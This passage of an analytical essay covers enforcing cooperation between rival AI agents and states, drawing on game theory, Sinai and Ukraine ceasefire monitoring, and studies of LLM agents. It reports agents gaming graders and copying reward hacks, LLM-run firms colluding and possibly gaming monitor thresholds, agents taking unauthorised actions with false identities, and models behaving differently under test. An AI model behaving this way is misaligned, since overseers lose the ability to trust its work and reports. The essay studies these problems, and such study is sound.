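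This happens however accurate the reports are, unless they are perfect. If the same slightly unreliable report is public, cooperation survives. The threat of punishment works again because, after a bad report, each side knows that the other has read it too and is about to choose bad, so its own best choice is also bad. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, likewise traces the mathematical difficulty of private reports to the players' lack of common information.

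The result assumes that each side always has one clearly best move and makes it. Wolitzky lists exceptions, such as correlated errors, or strategies that randomise so that the other side is always indifferent between cooperating and cheating. These randomising strategies resemble generous tit for tat. Theorists dispute how realistic they are, since any small preference could tip a player who is exactly indifferent.

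A shared record also helps with contrition, which failed over the strait because the first drone did not know that the second had wrongly recorded a close pass. Suppose both drones act only on the observer's record, and the observer makes the same mistake. The first drone's program can then check the record, find that the drone is listed as at fault, expect one close pass in return and not retaliate. The conflict ends after that one pass, even though the record was false.

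People cooperate more under private reports than the theory predicts. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) had 206 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Some saw each other's moves exactly. The others got reports that were wrong 10% of the time, public for one group and private for another. In the last games of each session, players cooperated in 58% of choices with public reports and 46% with private ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the opening round of those games, the rates were 73% and 61%, a statistically significant difference. Players who saw each other's moves exactly also cooperated only 46% of the time, so more accurate information did not necessarily produce more cooperation.

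The experiment is somewhat encouraging for rivals who have no shared record, but the players had little at stake and saw the full history after every game, which two navies would not. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research on price-fixing cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins, where firms with more to lose worked hard to share their sales figures with one another.

### Sensors in the Sinai passes

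From 1976 to 1980, the United States kept a record shared by the Israeli and Egyptian armies in the Sinai desert. Under an agreement of September 1975, Israel withdrew from the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for tanks across the peninsula, in exchange for outside monitoring. Israel wanted Americans to do the monitoring because the United Nations had withdrawn its observers at Egypt's request in 1967, shortly before a war. Egypt agreed. *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, an official American history, describes a narrow role for the Americans, who alerted all parties to apparent violations and left enforcement to UN troops.

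The mission had four fields of unattended sensors and three staffed watch stations. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998), a Sandia National Laboratories study, puts the area they covered at 620 square kilometres. The sensors responded to vibration, sound, magnetism, pressure and heat. *Camels not deterred by surveillance* (Torgerson), a press report from the mission's first year, quotes an official who said they picked up the tread of camels' hooves.

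Something set off a sensor 200 times a day on average, or about 287,000 times between February 1976 and January 1980, when the system closed. Over the same period the mission reported 90 violations, or one for every 3,200 activations. If each activation had sent an alarm straight to both capitals, they would have received one every seven minutes. Instead, operators compared readings from several kinds of sensor, looked through optical and night-vision equipment, and reported only what seemed to matter.

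Of the 90 violations, the mission attributed 67 to Israel and 2 to Egypt. Unidentified aircraft accounted for 19 and unidentified people for the other 2. So in almost a quarter of cases the observers knew what had happened but not who had done it, even in a nearly empty desert with few roads. Most of these cases involved aircraft, which suggests that small drones may also be hard to track.

According to Vannoni, all the violations were minor, and a joint commission of the parties resolved them easily. The monitoring cost $92.7 million, about a million dollars for each violation reported. However, the two armies feared a surprise attack, so reports that nothing was happening were also useful to them.

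Vannoni writes that confidence from American and UN monitoring was a major contributor to the 1979 peace treaty. It probably helped, but both governments also wanted the 1975 agreement to last, and there is no count of the violations the sensors missed. The passes were also unusually easy to watch, because a large force had to use one of two roads.

### The mission in eastern Ukraine

Observers had a much harder time in eastern Ukraine. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both Russia and Ukraine belong, kept an unarmed civilian mission there from 2014 to 2022. The mission recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 and about 135,000 in 2020. These figures include single explosions and bursts of gunfire, so they are not comparable with the 90 violations in the Sinai. Monitors heard many of the explosions but did not see them, and a monitor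 who hears a shell land at night learns little about who fired it. The mission's job was to report facts, and it did not formally assign blame.

The mission flew drones and installed cameras to cover places that patrols could not reach. Soldiers shot at the drones, and somebody often jammed their satellite navigation. In October 2018 the mission lost a long-range drone that had been following a convoy of trucks at night, near a part of the Russian border that Ukraine's government did not control. Armed men also turned patrols back at checkpoints, most often in areas held by Russian-backed forces.

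Refusing observers access makes their count of violations biased as well as incomplete. Suppose each side commits 100 violations, and observers detect 90% of one side's but only 30% of the other's because the other side obstructs them. They will report 90 violations by the first side and 30 by the second, so the side that obstructed them will appear to have committed a third as many. An agreement can reduce the incentive to obstruct by making obstruction itself a breach, since observers always know when somebody has turned them back. Jamming is harder to address because observers may not know who jammed a drone, or whether it was jammed at all rather than broken.

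### When the evidence is software

The observers in the Sinai and Ukraine were looking for trucks, troops and shellfire. An observer over the strait may also need to know whether a person is controlling a drone. The drone's appearance does not reveal this, because the same aircraft can fly under remote control on one flight and under its own program on the next. Its behaviour gives some clues. A drone that responds to a manoeuvre within a twentieth of a second is reacting without human input, and one that continues a complicated task while its radio link is jammed is probably operating autonomously. A slow reaction does not show that a person is in control, because the owner may have programmed a delay.

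The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that came from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026). They see no equivalent for AI, writing that no existing method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

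Testing how strongly a model reacts to an opponent's moves can give an estimate but not a guarantee, because the model might behave differently if it recognised the test, and its owner could replace it the next day. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI instead, because inspectors can measure it. They present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

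Engineers can make evidence from inside a system harder to fake. In a signed log, the computer signs each entry with a secret key and includes a short fingerprint of the previous entry, so anyone can check that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries in the middle. If the owner also sends the latest fingerprint to the observer every minute, the owner cannot secretly rewrite anything logged before the last one was sent. Signing does not reveal entries that were false from the start or events the computer never recorded, so the program that keeps the log has to be out of the agent's reach. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, similarly argues that a second AI model works as a monitor only if the first cannot rewrite the evidence.

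An agent identifier ties an action to a key and, through a register, to an owner, as a number plate ties a car to its keeper. It can establish whose agent acted if the agent used its own key. But the key may have been stolen, and an owner who regrets its agent's action can claim that it was. An agent without an identifier stays anonymous, like the 19 aircraft over the Sinai.

Hardware attestation shows which software a computer has loaded. A security chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An observer that has inspected a version of the drone's program containing the automatic pause can confirm that the drone is running that version. The observer still doesn't know whether the version is free of faults, or whether a second computer on board can override the first. Both states also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is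 awkward if the manufacturer is from one of them.

A language model adds another difficulty because its behaviour depends on its instructions as well as the model itself. Elbaum and Panter cut their model's escalation score by more than half by adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions. A fingerprint of the model alone would not have changed, so attestation would have to cover the instructions too.

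Suppose a drone over the strait has all of these protections and jams its neighbour. The observer could establish that a registered drone, running an approved program, recorded a jamming command at a particular second, just after recording a targeting radar signal. It could not tell whether that signal was real or faked without the neighbour's log or a receiver of its own.

Collecting so much evidence is also expensive. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that a bank cannot practically store every reasoning step and tool call of the agents that sign up its customers. The records are also scattered among companies that do not share them, and they have no common format. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating on the riskiest uses. They give the example of a safety check at Anthropic, whose computing overhead fell from 23%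 to about 1% once the company ran a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what looked suspicious.

They also mention that network engineers often record only one data packet in a thousand. That is enough to measure how busy a network is, but if only one entry shows who moved first, the sample has a one in a thousand chance of including it. Agents that act against each other would need complete records of a few things, such as every hostile measure and what prompted it, and could do without most other records.

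An observer with complete access can still be slow to notice a problem. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. Two agents that each moved once a second could complete 7,200 rounds in that time.

### Outsiders inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to let outsiders see some of their internal evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

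OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors can see what no radar or web page would reveal, such as an agent's instructions and what it did before anyone outside noticed. But the company being assessed agrees to the terms, and a redaction might remove a detail that another company needs. In the Sinai, by contrast, the Americans reported to both sides. If two companies' agents had provoked each other, an assessor inside one company would see only half of the exchange. METR is on both lists, so it comes closest to seeing both halves, but it could compare the two companies' records only if both allowed it.

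Incident reports could bring the two halves together if the rules required the right information. On 16 October 2026, three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for what they call control incidents. Eurasia Review summarises the definition as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. The agencies recommend that developers notify those affected, preserve evidence, share information, and check that they have contained the problem before restarting.

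The definition fits a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that agents had taken unauthorised action in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. The institute had switched off some safeguards and given the agents internet access, so the rate does not apply to products on sale.

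The definition does not fit the two drones over the strait, because every step they took was in their instructions. It also does not fit SIPRI's two cyber agents, as long as each attacks or defends in ways its owner permits. Neither owner would have a control incident to report, even if the exchange between the agents had done serious damage.

European rules may have a similar gap. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and the European Commission drafted guidelines on how to apply it. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised the draft for assuming that a single system causes each incident. They pointed to German petrol stations, where prices rose as pricing programs reacted to each other, without explicit agreement between the owners. They also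 objected that the draft gave users, researchers and other outsiders no structured way to report incidents. They were advocating changes that they had already proposed in the Commission's consultation.

The objection about outsiders matters most when both owners have a reason to keep quiet. A shipping company whose radar recorded the whole encounter over the strait could supply the one record that neither state controls, but only if somebody is ready to receive it. A report form could also require every owner to state which other agents were involved, what they did just before, and whose clock timed the events. An investigator could then match two reports of the same encounter, even if each owner believed its own agent had done nothing wrong.

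## Enforcement on a platform that a third party runs

An investigator who has matched two reports of the same encounter still needs somebody with the power to act on them. On a stock exchange, an online marketplace or a platform for AI agents, the operator has that power.

Suppose two shops use AI agents to sell on the same marketplace. One agent places sham orders for the other's stock, so that real customers find it sold out, and the other does the same in return. The operator could pause the whole market with a circuit breaker, but it also has four narrower ways to intervene. It can act on behalf of both shops, if they delegate the decision to it. It can enforce payments between them, or hold deposits that they forfeit if they break the rules. It can impose sanctions such as fines. It can also remove an agent's access, for a week or permanently.

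### How large a penalty has to be

A shop that cares only about money will stop placing sham orders if it expects to lose at least as much as it gains. Let p be the chance that the operator detects a breach and punishes it, S the penalty and G the gain. The deterrence condition is then:

p × S ≥ G

If a round of sham orders earns $100 and the operator catches one in four, the penalty has to be at least $400. A fine that just takes back the $100 works only if the operator catches every breach.

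The operator may be unable to collect a $400 penalty from an owner who keeps no money on the platform. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for an economy of agents with many different owners, therefore requires a deposit from each owner at registration. The penalty is then the part of the deposit that the owner forfeits. If the operator catches one breach in five and takes half the deposit, the deposit must be at least ten times the gain from a breach. Doubling the detection rate would halve the required deposit, which matters to small owners who cannot tie up much money.

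When an agent is removed from a platform, its owner loses what the agent would have earned there beyond what it can earn elsewhere. Suppose an agent makes 2 points a round on the platform, could make 1 elsewhere, and expects to stay for four more rounds. Its owner would lose 4 points if it were excluded, so a breach that gains 1 point is not worthwhile if the operator catches at least a quarter of breaches. But if the owner can register the same program under a new name for half a point, the owner loses only that half point, and even certain detection would not deter the breach. Exclusion therefore depends on tying each agent to an owner. It also has little effect on an agent that was about to leave anyway.

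### How false accusations drive honest agents away

A larger penalty can make up for poor detection, but honest agents will sometimes pay it too. Let f be the chance that the operator wrongly punishes an honest agent in a given round, and v what such an agent earns from the round. If f × S is more than v, the honest agent does better to leave. Wrongful punishment also weakens deterrence, because an agent that risks a penalty either way has less to lose by breaking the rules. The penalty therefore has to fall between two limits:

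G / (p − f) ≤ S ≤ v / f

Suppose again that a breach earns an extra $100, that the operator catches a quarter of breaches, and that an honest agent earns $20 a round. If the operator wrongly punishes honest agents in 1% of rounds, any penalty between about $417 and $2,000 deters breaches without driving honest agents away. If the rate is 5%, no penalty works, because deterrence takes at least $500 but honest agents leave once the penalty exceeds $400. At $450, an honest agent would lose an average of $2.50 a round and leave, while an agent that placed sham orders would still make an average of $7.50 and stay.

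### A mediator that moves for both sides

A mediator can prevent a breach without detecting or punishing one. Consider a prisoner's dilemma with smaller payoffs than in the drone example. Each side gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without a mediator, two self-interested agents both defect and get 1 point each.

Now suppose a mediator announces that it will move for anyone who delegates to it. It cooperates for both sides if both delegate, and defects on the delegating side's behalf if only one does. The table gives one side's payoff for each combination of choices.

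| This side's choice | Other side delegates | Other side cooperates on its own | Other side defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate without the mediator | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect without the mediator | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the other side has delegated, delegating yields 2 and staying out yields at most 1. Delegating yields at least as much as defecting, whatever the other side does. An owner can therefore delegate without trusting the other owner, but it must trust the mediator to follow the announced plan.

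The plan fails if the mediator also cooperates for a side that delegates alone, because the other side can then stay out, defect and collect 3 points while the delegator gets nothing. Even a good plan may go unused, because if both sides stay out and defect, neither gains by being the only one to delegate. A real operator may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. With the two shops, defecting for a lone delegator would mean placing sham orders in its name. The operator could instead let that shop's own agent respond, which preserves the incentive but lets the fight continue.

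A contract can solve the same game with a transfer of points. Suppose both sides agree that anyone who defects alone will give the other 1.5 points. The lone defector then gets 1.5 points instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it would have got by cooperating. Its victim gets 1.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 it would have got by also defecting. So each side does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. The penalty of 1.5 exceeds the gain of 1 from defecting, which satisfies the deterrence condition when detection is certain.

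### Which mechanisms do language models use well?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two mechanisms with repetition and reputation. It used four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. In the traveller's dilemma, each of two players does best by naming a price just below the other's. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a common pot.

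The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each was told to maximise its own points, and every match-up was run three times. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round but could see a new partner's record. For mediation and contracts, the players proposed their own designs, voted on them and played under the winning design.

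The scores below run from 0, the payoff if everyone defects, to 1, the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result of a calculation in which better-scoring models gradually replace the others, as they might if owners kept switching to whichever model worked best. The researchers could not do this calculation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after better models take over |
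|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost all the time. In theory, all the mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences in results come from how well the models used them. Reputation worked worst, and it worked even less well when the models were shown more of it. Contracts and mediation differ mostly because GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate to the mediator even when its plan made delegating the sensible choice, and the gap disappears when weaker models are excluded.

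The software in these games carried out every contract and delegation perfectly and for free. The scores therefore show how readily selfish models accept enforcement that works, but not how well a real operator would provide it.

### A marketplace with saboteurs

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) tested similar mechanisms in a messier, simulated setting. Eighteen agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. They bartered with a limited set of neighbours for 200 rounds, and any agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. From round 51 the researchers added saboteurs that always did this, until 16 of the 34 agents were saboteurs. The table ranks eight arrangements by the honest agents' average total gain over the 200 rounds.

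| Arrangement | How it worked | Honest agents' gains |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Operator completed a trade if both sides delegated it | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents could drop neighbours and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | Software warned, fined and suspended offenders | 1,288 |
| Talk only | Agents could only negotiate and warn each other | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Signed terms with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
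| Reputation | Everyone saw a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Victims could pay to bring a case | 852 |
| Paid punishment | An agent could spend 1 point to cost another 3 | 685 |

Mediation again did well, but contracts, which ranked first in CoopEval, did worse than talk alone, probably because they required more work. In CoopEval, the players voted once and the winning contract then covered the game. In the marketplace, agents had to propose, review and sign a new contract for each deal, and many chose not to. Agents completed 2,717 trades in the contract condition, compared with 12,563 with talk alone. About a fifth of the contracts that came due were breached, which made agents who had paid a penalty even less willing to sign another.

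The complaints system had a similar flaw. A victim paid 1 point to file, received 3 if the case succeeded, and paid another 2 if it failed. If the filing fee was not refunded, filing was worthwhile only if the victim was at least 60% sure of winning. Ng and Shen report that these charges discouraged agents from filing and that defectors rarely faced a case. The charge for a failed complaint protects honest agents from false accusations, but it also deters accurate ones.

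The researchers then attacked the mediated market with saboteurs that ran on the same language model and could make accusations. Crude lies did little damage, because honest agents could check them against a public record of trades. The sixth and most effective version cited real trades and invented a motive for them. It might tell one agent, for example, that a reliable partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. The record could confirm the trade but could not show whether the accusation was true. Suspicion made honest agents trade less with each other, even though nobody had fined or excluded the accused. Over the first 50 rounds of this attack, honest agents made 1,367 trades with each other, 28.5% fewer than the 1,912 they made in the same period under the simple saboteurs. Some of the fall may be due to the bait offers that the saboteurs also sent.

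Mediation limited the harm, because two agents that doubted each other could still delegate a trade safely. The honest agents' total gains fell by only 13.3%. However, the researchers ran each arrangement and each attack just once, and their first, clumsiest attack appeared to raise the honest agents' gains by 14%. They suggest that those saboteurs accidentally made trading easier, but the rise might also be partly chance. The 13.3% fall and mediation's 15% lead over choice of partners might be partly chance too. Its 29% lead over talk alone is somewhat more reliable, especially since CoopEval also ranked mediation highly.

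### Fines in a simulated duopoly

The strongest evidence for sanctions comes from a market experiment in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026). Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and each product's price fell as they made more of it. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other to keep prices high. Earlier research had found that language models learned to do this without being told to.

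The experiment had three conditions, with 90 runs of each, spread over six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first, the firms simply pursued profit. In the second, each firm's prompt prohibited collusion. In the third, a monitoring program checked the public figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing output together. If the signs persisted, a second program issued a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 75% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. It recorded each step in a log that nobody could alter without detection. Firms knew their current status and could return to good standing by competing again.

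Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules, 44.4% of those with the written prohibition and 5.6% of those with sanctions. The small reduction under the prohibition was not reliable, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the prohibition than without it. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings.

The deterrence condition suggests why the fines could work even with imperfect detection. Suppose a firm earns 100 a round by competing and 120 by colluding. A 35% fine takes 42, so it deters collusion if the monitor catches at least 48% of colluding rounds. With a 75% fine the monitor needs to catch 22%, and with a 100% fine 17%. A prohibition in the prompt carries no penalty, so by the same condition it doesn't deter a firm that cares only about profit. In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build a general argument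 on this. They doubt that training can guarantee good behaviour once agents interact, and propose changing the payoffs so that obeying the rules is each agent's best response.

The monitor watched for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two measures to score collusion, so firms that learned to keep those figures low while colluding in some other way would have counted as a success. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. They also set the monitor to avoid false accusations, but the experiment included no firms known to be competing honestly, so it can't show how often the monitor would have fined such firms. The monitor acted in 81 of the 90 runs. Many of those actions were probably justified, since every run without rules had shown at least mild signs of collusion.

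### From collusion to escalation

The experiment tests collusion, which is close to the opposite of escalation because colluding firms compete too little. The written prohibition didn't stop collusion and probably wouldn't stop escalation either, because an agent told to win has as much reason to ignore a rule against sham orders as a rule against dividing the market. The fines worked against collusion, but they are less certain to work against escalation.

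A firm in a collusive arrangement could usually earn more for a while by breaking it, so a fine for colluding adds to its existing incentive to leave. But an agent that stops escalating first may lose stock or customers while the other continues. A fine for escalating has to outweigh that loss as well as the gain from escalating.

Fault is also harder to assign for sham orders than for market division. When two firms divide a market, both break the rule, and the operator can fine both without finding out who began. If the operator fines both shops for sham orders, the aggressor can get its victim fined by provoking it to retaliate. If it fines only the shop that started, it needs a reliable record of the order of events, and the other shop can retaliate without being fined. A better rule might allow a limited response and fine any shop that exceeds it, which would cap each side's multiplier.

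Sanctions may also come too late. In the runs that used them, the first took effect at about the fifth round. The two booksellers' prices would have more than tripled by then, which does little harm if nobody buys. But if agents attacked each other's networks for five rounds, they could do damage that no fine would repair. Sanctions therefore seem best suited to gradual, reversible conflicts, such as price wars and sham orders. For anything faster or more destructive, the operator would do better to block the action in advance.

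An operator that tries to calm a conflict can also cause collusion. If two pricing programs are undercutting each other, a mediator that persuades both to stop has organised a cartel, and customers pay higher prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among agents can harm everyone else. To tell a destructive fight from healthy competition, the operator has to consider people outside the dispute.

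### Cheating that spreads after the operator rejects it

Sanctions on one agent are also supposed to deter the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments that give reason to doubt this. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade them to tailor the code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete properly. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model.

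When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. In another, the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author. This cut copying from 96% to 68%.

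These results hardly test deterrence, so they do not contradict the market experiment. The only consequence of rejection was a failed task, and honest code would have failed it too. Even the line about the audit described a penalty for somebody else, and the agents that read it had never been fined. Still, the 68% gives an operator reason to doubt that punishing one agent will deter many others.

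Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The agents may have taken the label as permission, or they may simply have found a method in the record that worked. They copied rejected cheats, which supports the second explanation. If it is right, an operator that publishes full details of a breach may be teaching other agents how to commit it. This hardly mattered in the simulated duopoly, because making less of a product takes no special method, but a clever way to place sham orders is worth copying. The operator could publish the rule, the offender and the penalty, and keep the method out of anything that agents read. The owners, or an auditor they trust, would still need to see the method to check that the penalty was fair. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading.

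When an honest teammate posted a warning about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it had been accepted. An operator should therefore check work before accepting it, and Vaid recommends using tests that the agents cannot see. The pattern may depend on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, so it is unclear whether hostile acts between rivals' agents would spread in the same way.

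Agents' reports of misconduct by other agents are useful to an operator that can act on them, but the operator cannot count on getting any. In a Google DeepMind experiment described by tbreak, one of a group of agents solving mathematical problems found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and the group cleared its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others during OpenAI's incident of July 2026. The paper suggests that agents probably found the secret message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted the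 agents least likely to object.

### When the enforcer errs, fails or takes sides

All of this assumes that the operator is competent, honest and running. If its systems go down, the chance of detection drops to zero for everybody at once, and agents that relied on it may have no defences of their own. A mediator can at least fail safely. In Ng and Shen's marketplace, the mediator could cancel a trade, which left both sides with the goods they had brought. An operator could cancel trades automatically whenever the mediator stops responding.

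Money can also bias an enforcer. A marketplace that earns a fee on each order profits from a bidding war between two agents, so it has a reason to delay pausing one. An operator that keeps the fines has a reason to find more offences. *AgentCity* would use transaction fees and forfeited deposits to help pay for its own governance, but under its default settings it would take in $51,000 a month and spend $98,700. Ruan and Zhang expect people to adjust the settings until income matches spending, but in the meantime the shortfall would put pressure on whoever decides the cases. Paying fines to the victims would remove that temptation but give other agents a reason to make false accusations.

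*AgentCity* tries to avoid a single powerful enforcer by dividing responsibilities. Agents propose and vote on rules for particular tasks, software carries them out on a public blockchain, and a panel of at least five people decides disputes and can freeze an agent. The panel members put up deposits, and Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough members would cost 67% to 80% of the value of the work at stake. That should deter a thief who wants the money, but perhaps not a state or competitor willing to pay more than the work is worth to make it fail.

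Even so, Ruan and Zhang concede a "trust concentration" in one role. A software agent translates the rules that the other agents have agreed on into the code that governs them, and an attacker who took control of it could hide a back door in that code. A separate program has to do the final conversion, and automatic checks would catch crude tampering. But if an attacker controlled both the agent and that program, Ruan and Zhang estimate that a well-hidden back door would have a 50% to 70% chance of passing every check, including human review. The estimate rests on their guess that reviewers would spot 30% to 50% of such back doors. They call the risk unacceptable for critical infrastructure and propose having several independent agents translate the same rules and compare results.

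Ruan and Zhang also accept that their design offers no defence if the panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile. The agents would pass harmful rules, the software would enforce them and the panel would let it happen. How well the design works in milder conditions is unknown, because the main experiments were still running when they described it.

Owners can also protect themselves against a bad operator by moving their agents to another platform. This works only if another platform exists and moving is easy. But agents that break the rules can leave a strict platform just as easily, and when two rivals' agents meet outside any platform, no operator can take their deposits or remove their access.

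## Enforcement between rivals with no common authority

Neither state has paid a deposit for the drones it flies over the strait, and no operator can ground both fleets. In an essay on "flash war" for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton still propose a circuit breaker for armed forces, tied to an "escalation metric". The metric might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Arms treaties would require states to build the breaker into all their military AI, including programs that only advise commanders. If fighting escalated too quickly, the breakers on every side would temporarily pause or reduce offensive action. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

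### A switch in every weapon

A battlefield has no operator who can halt both sides' systems, so the treaty that Brown and colleagues propose would put a switch in every system. Each state would control its own switches, and they may not trip at the same time. Suppose the threshold is 20 armed craft over a strait, and one state's radar counts 21 while the other's counts 19. The first state's drones would stop and the second's would carry on. A neutral radar could settle the count, but each state would still control its own switches.

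The exemption for surveillance also covers target acquisition, so even during a pause, the second drone could have left on the targeting radar that provoked the jamming. To prevent this, a treaty would have to class targeting radar as offensive.

Brown and colleagues also worry that an aggressor could reach its goals without tripping the breaker. This is easy if the breaker measures only how fast a force grows. If it trips when the number of armed craft doubles within a day, a state that adds 90% a day never trips it and has 89 times as many craft after a week. A cap on the total would prevent that, but the aggressor could then stay just below the cap.

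They suggest designing the metric to catch subtler aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion. A more sensitive metric would cause more false trips, and a state that had just gained ground could trip it on purpose to lock in the gain. Somebody would also have to decide who the defender is. After the misread sensor, both owners would have claimed the exemption, and if both had then responded in exact proportion, the exchange would never have died down.

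Their last answer is that a defender's short-term defeat is better than a wider war. That may well be true for the world as a whole, but the state that expects to be the defender also has to find the treaty acceptable enough to sign.

As a precedent, the essay cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors monitor the worldwide ban. The comparison is weak on the most important point, verification. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms-control inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards. An inspector can sample a chemical or count shells as a state destroys them, but a breaker is software, and its owner could disable it once the inspectors had left. The organisation also works slowly and has no army. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had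 used chemical weapons in 2017.

Even treaties with good verification last only as long as the parties want them. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### When an agreement enforces itself

States often keep agreements that nobody can enforce, because they expect to lose more later than they would gain now by breaking them. In the prisoner's dilemma from the shared platform, a state gets 3 points for breaking the agreement alone, while each state gets 2 if both keep it and 1 if both break it. Each state threatens to abandon the agreement for good after a single breach. The threat is believable because once both states expect the other to break the agreement, each does best by breaking it too.

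Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next encounter compared with the present one. It is below 1 if the state is impatient or if there may not be another encounter. The two choices are then worth:

keep the agreement: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

break it now: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if δ is one half or more. In general, with T for the payoff from breaking it alone, R for mutual compliance and P for mutual breach, the condition is:

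δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

A large advantage from striking first raises T. If a surprise breach earns 11 points instead of 3, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It rises further if a strike can destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. Suppose a breach has a chance k of permanently disabling the other state, after which the attacker gets 3 points in every round. The required weight is then 1/[2(1 − k)], so no amount of patience is enough if k is one half or more.

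Poor observation raises the bar as well. Let d be the chance that a breach leads to a public report, and f the chance of a false report in a round when both sides comply. If any report ends the agreement, the condition becomes:

δ ≥ 1/(1 + d − 2f)

| Situation | Smallest weight on the next encounter that sustains the agreement |
|---|---|
| Every breach comes to light and earns 3 points | 0.50 |
| Half of breaches come to light | 0.67 |
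| Half come to light, and 5% of peaceful rounds bring a false report | 0.71 |
| Every breach comes to light, but a breach earns 11 points | 0.90 |
| A breach has a one-in-four chance of disabling the other side | 0.67 |
| A breach has an even chance of disabling the other side | No weight is enough |

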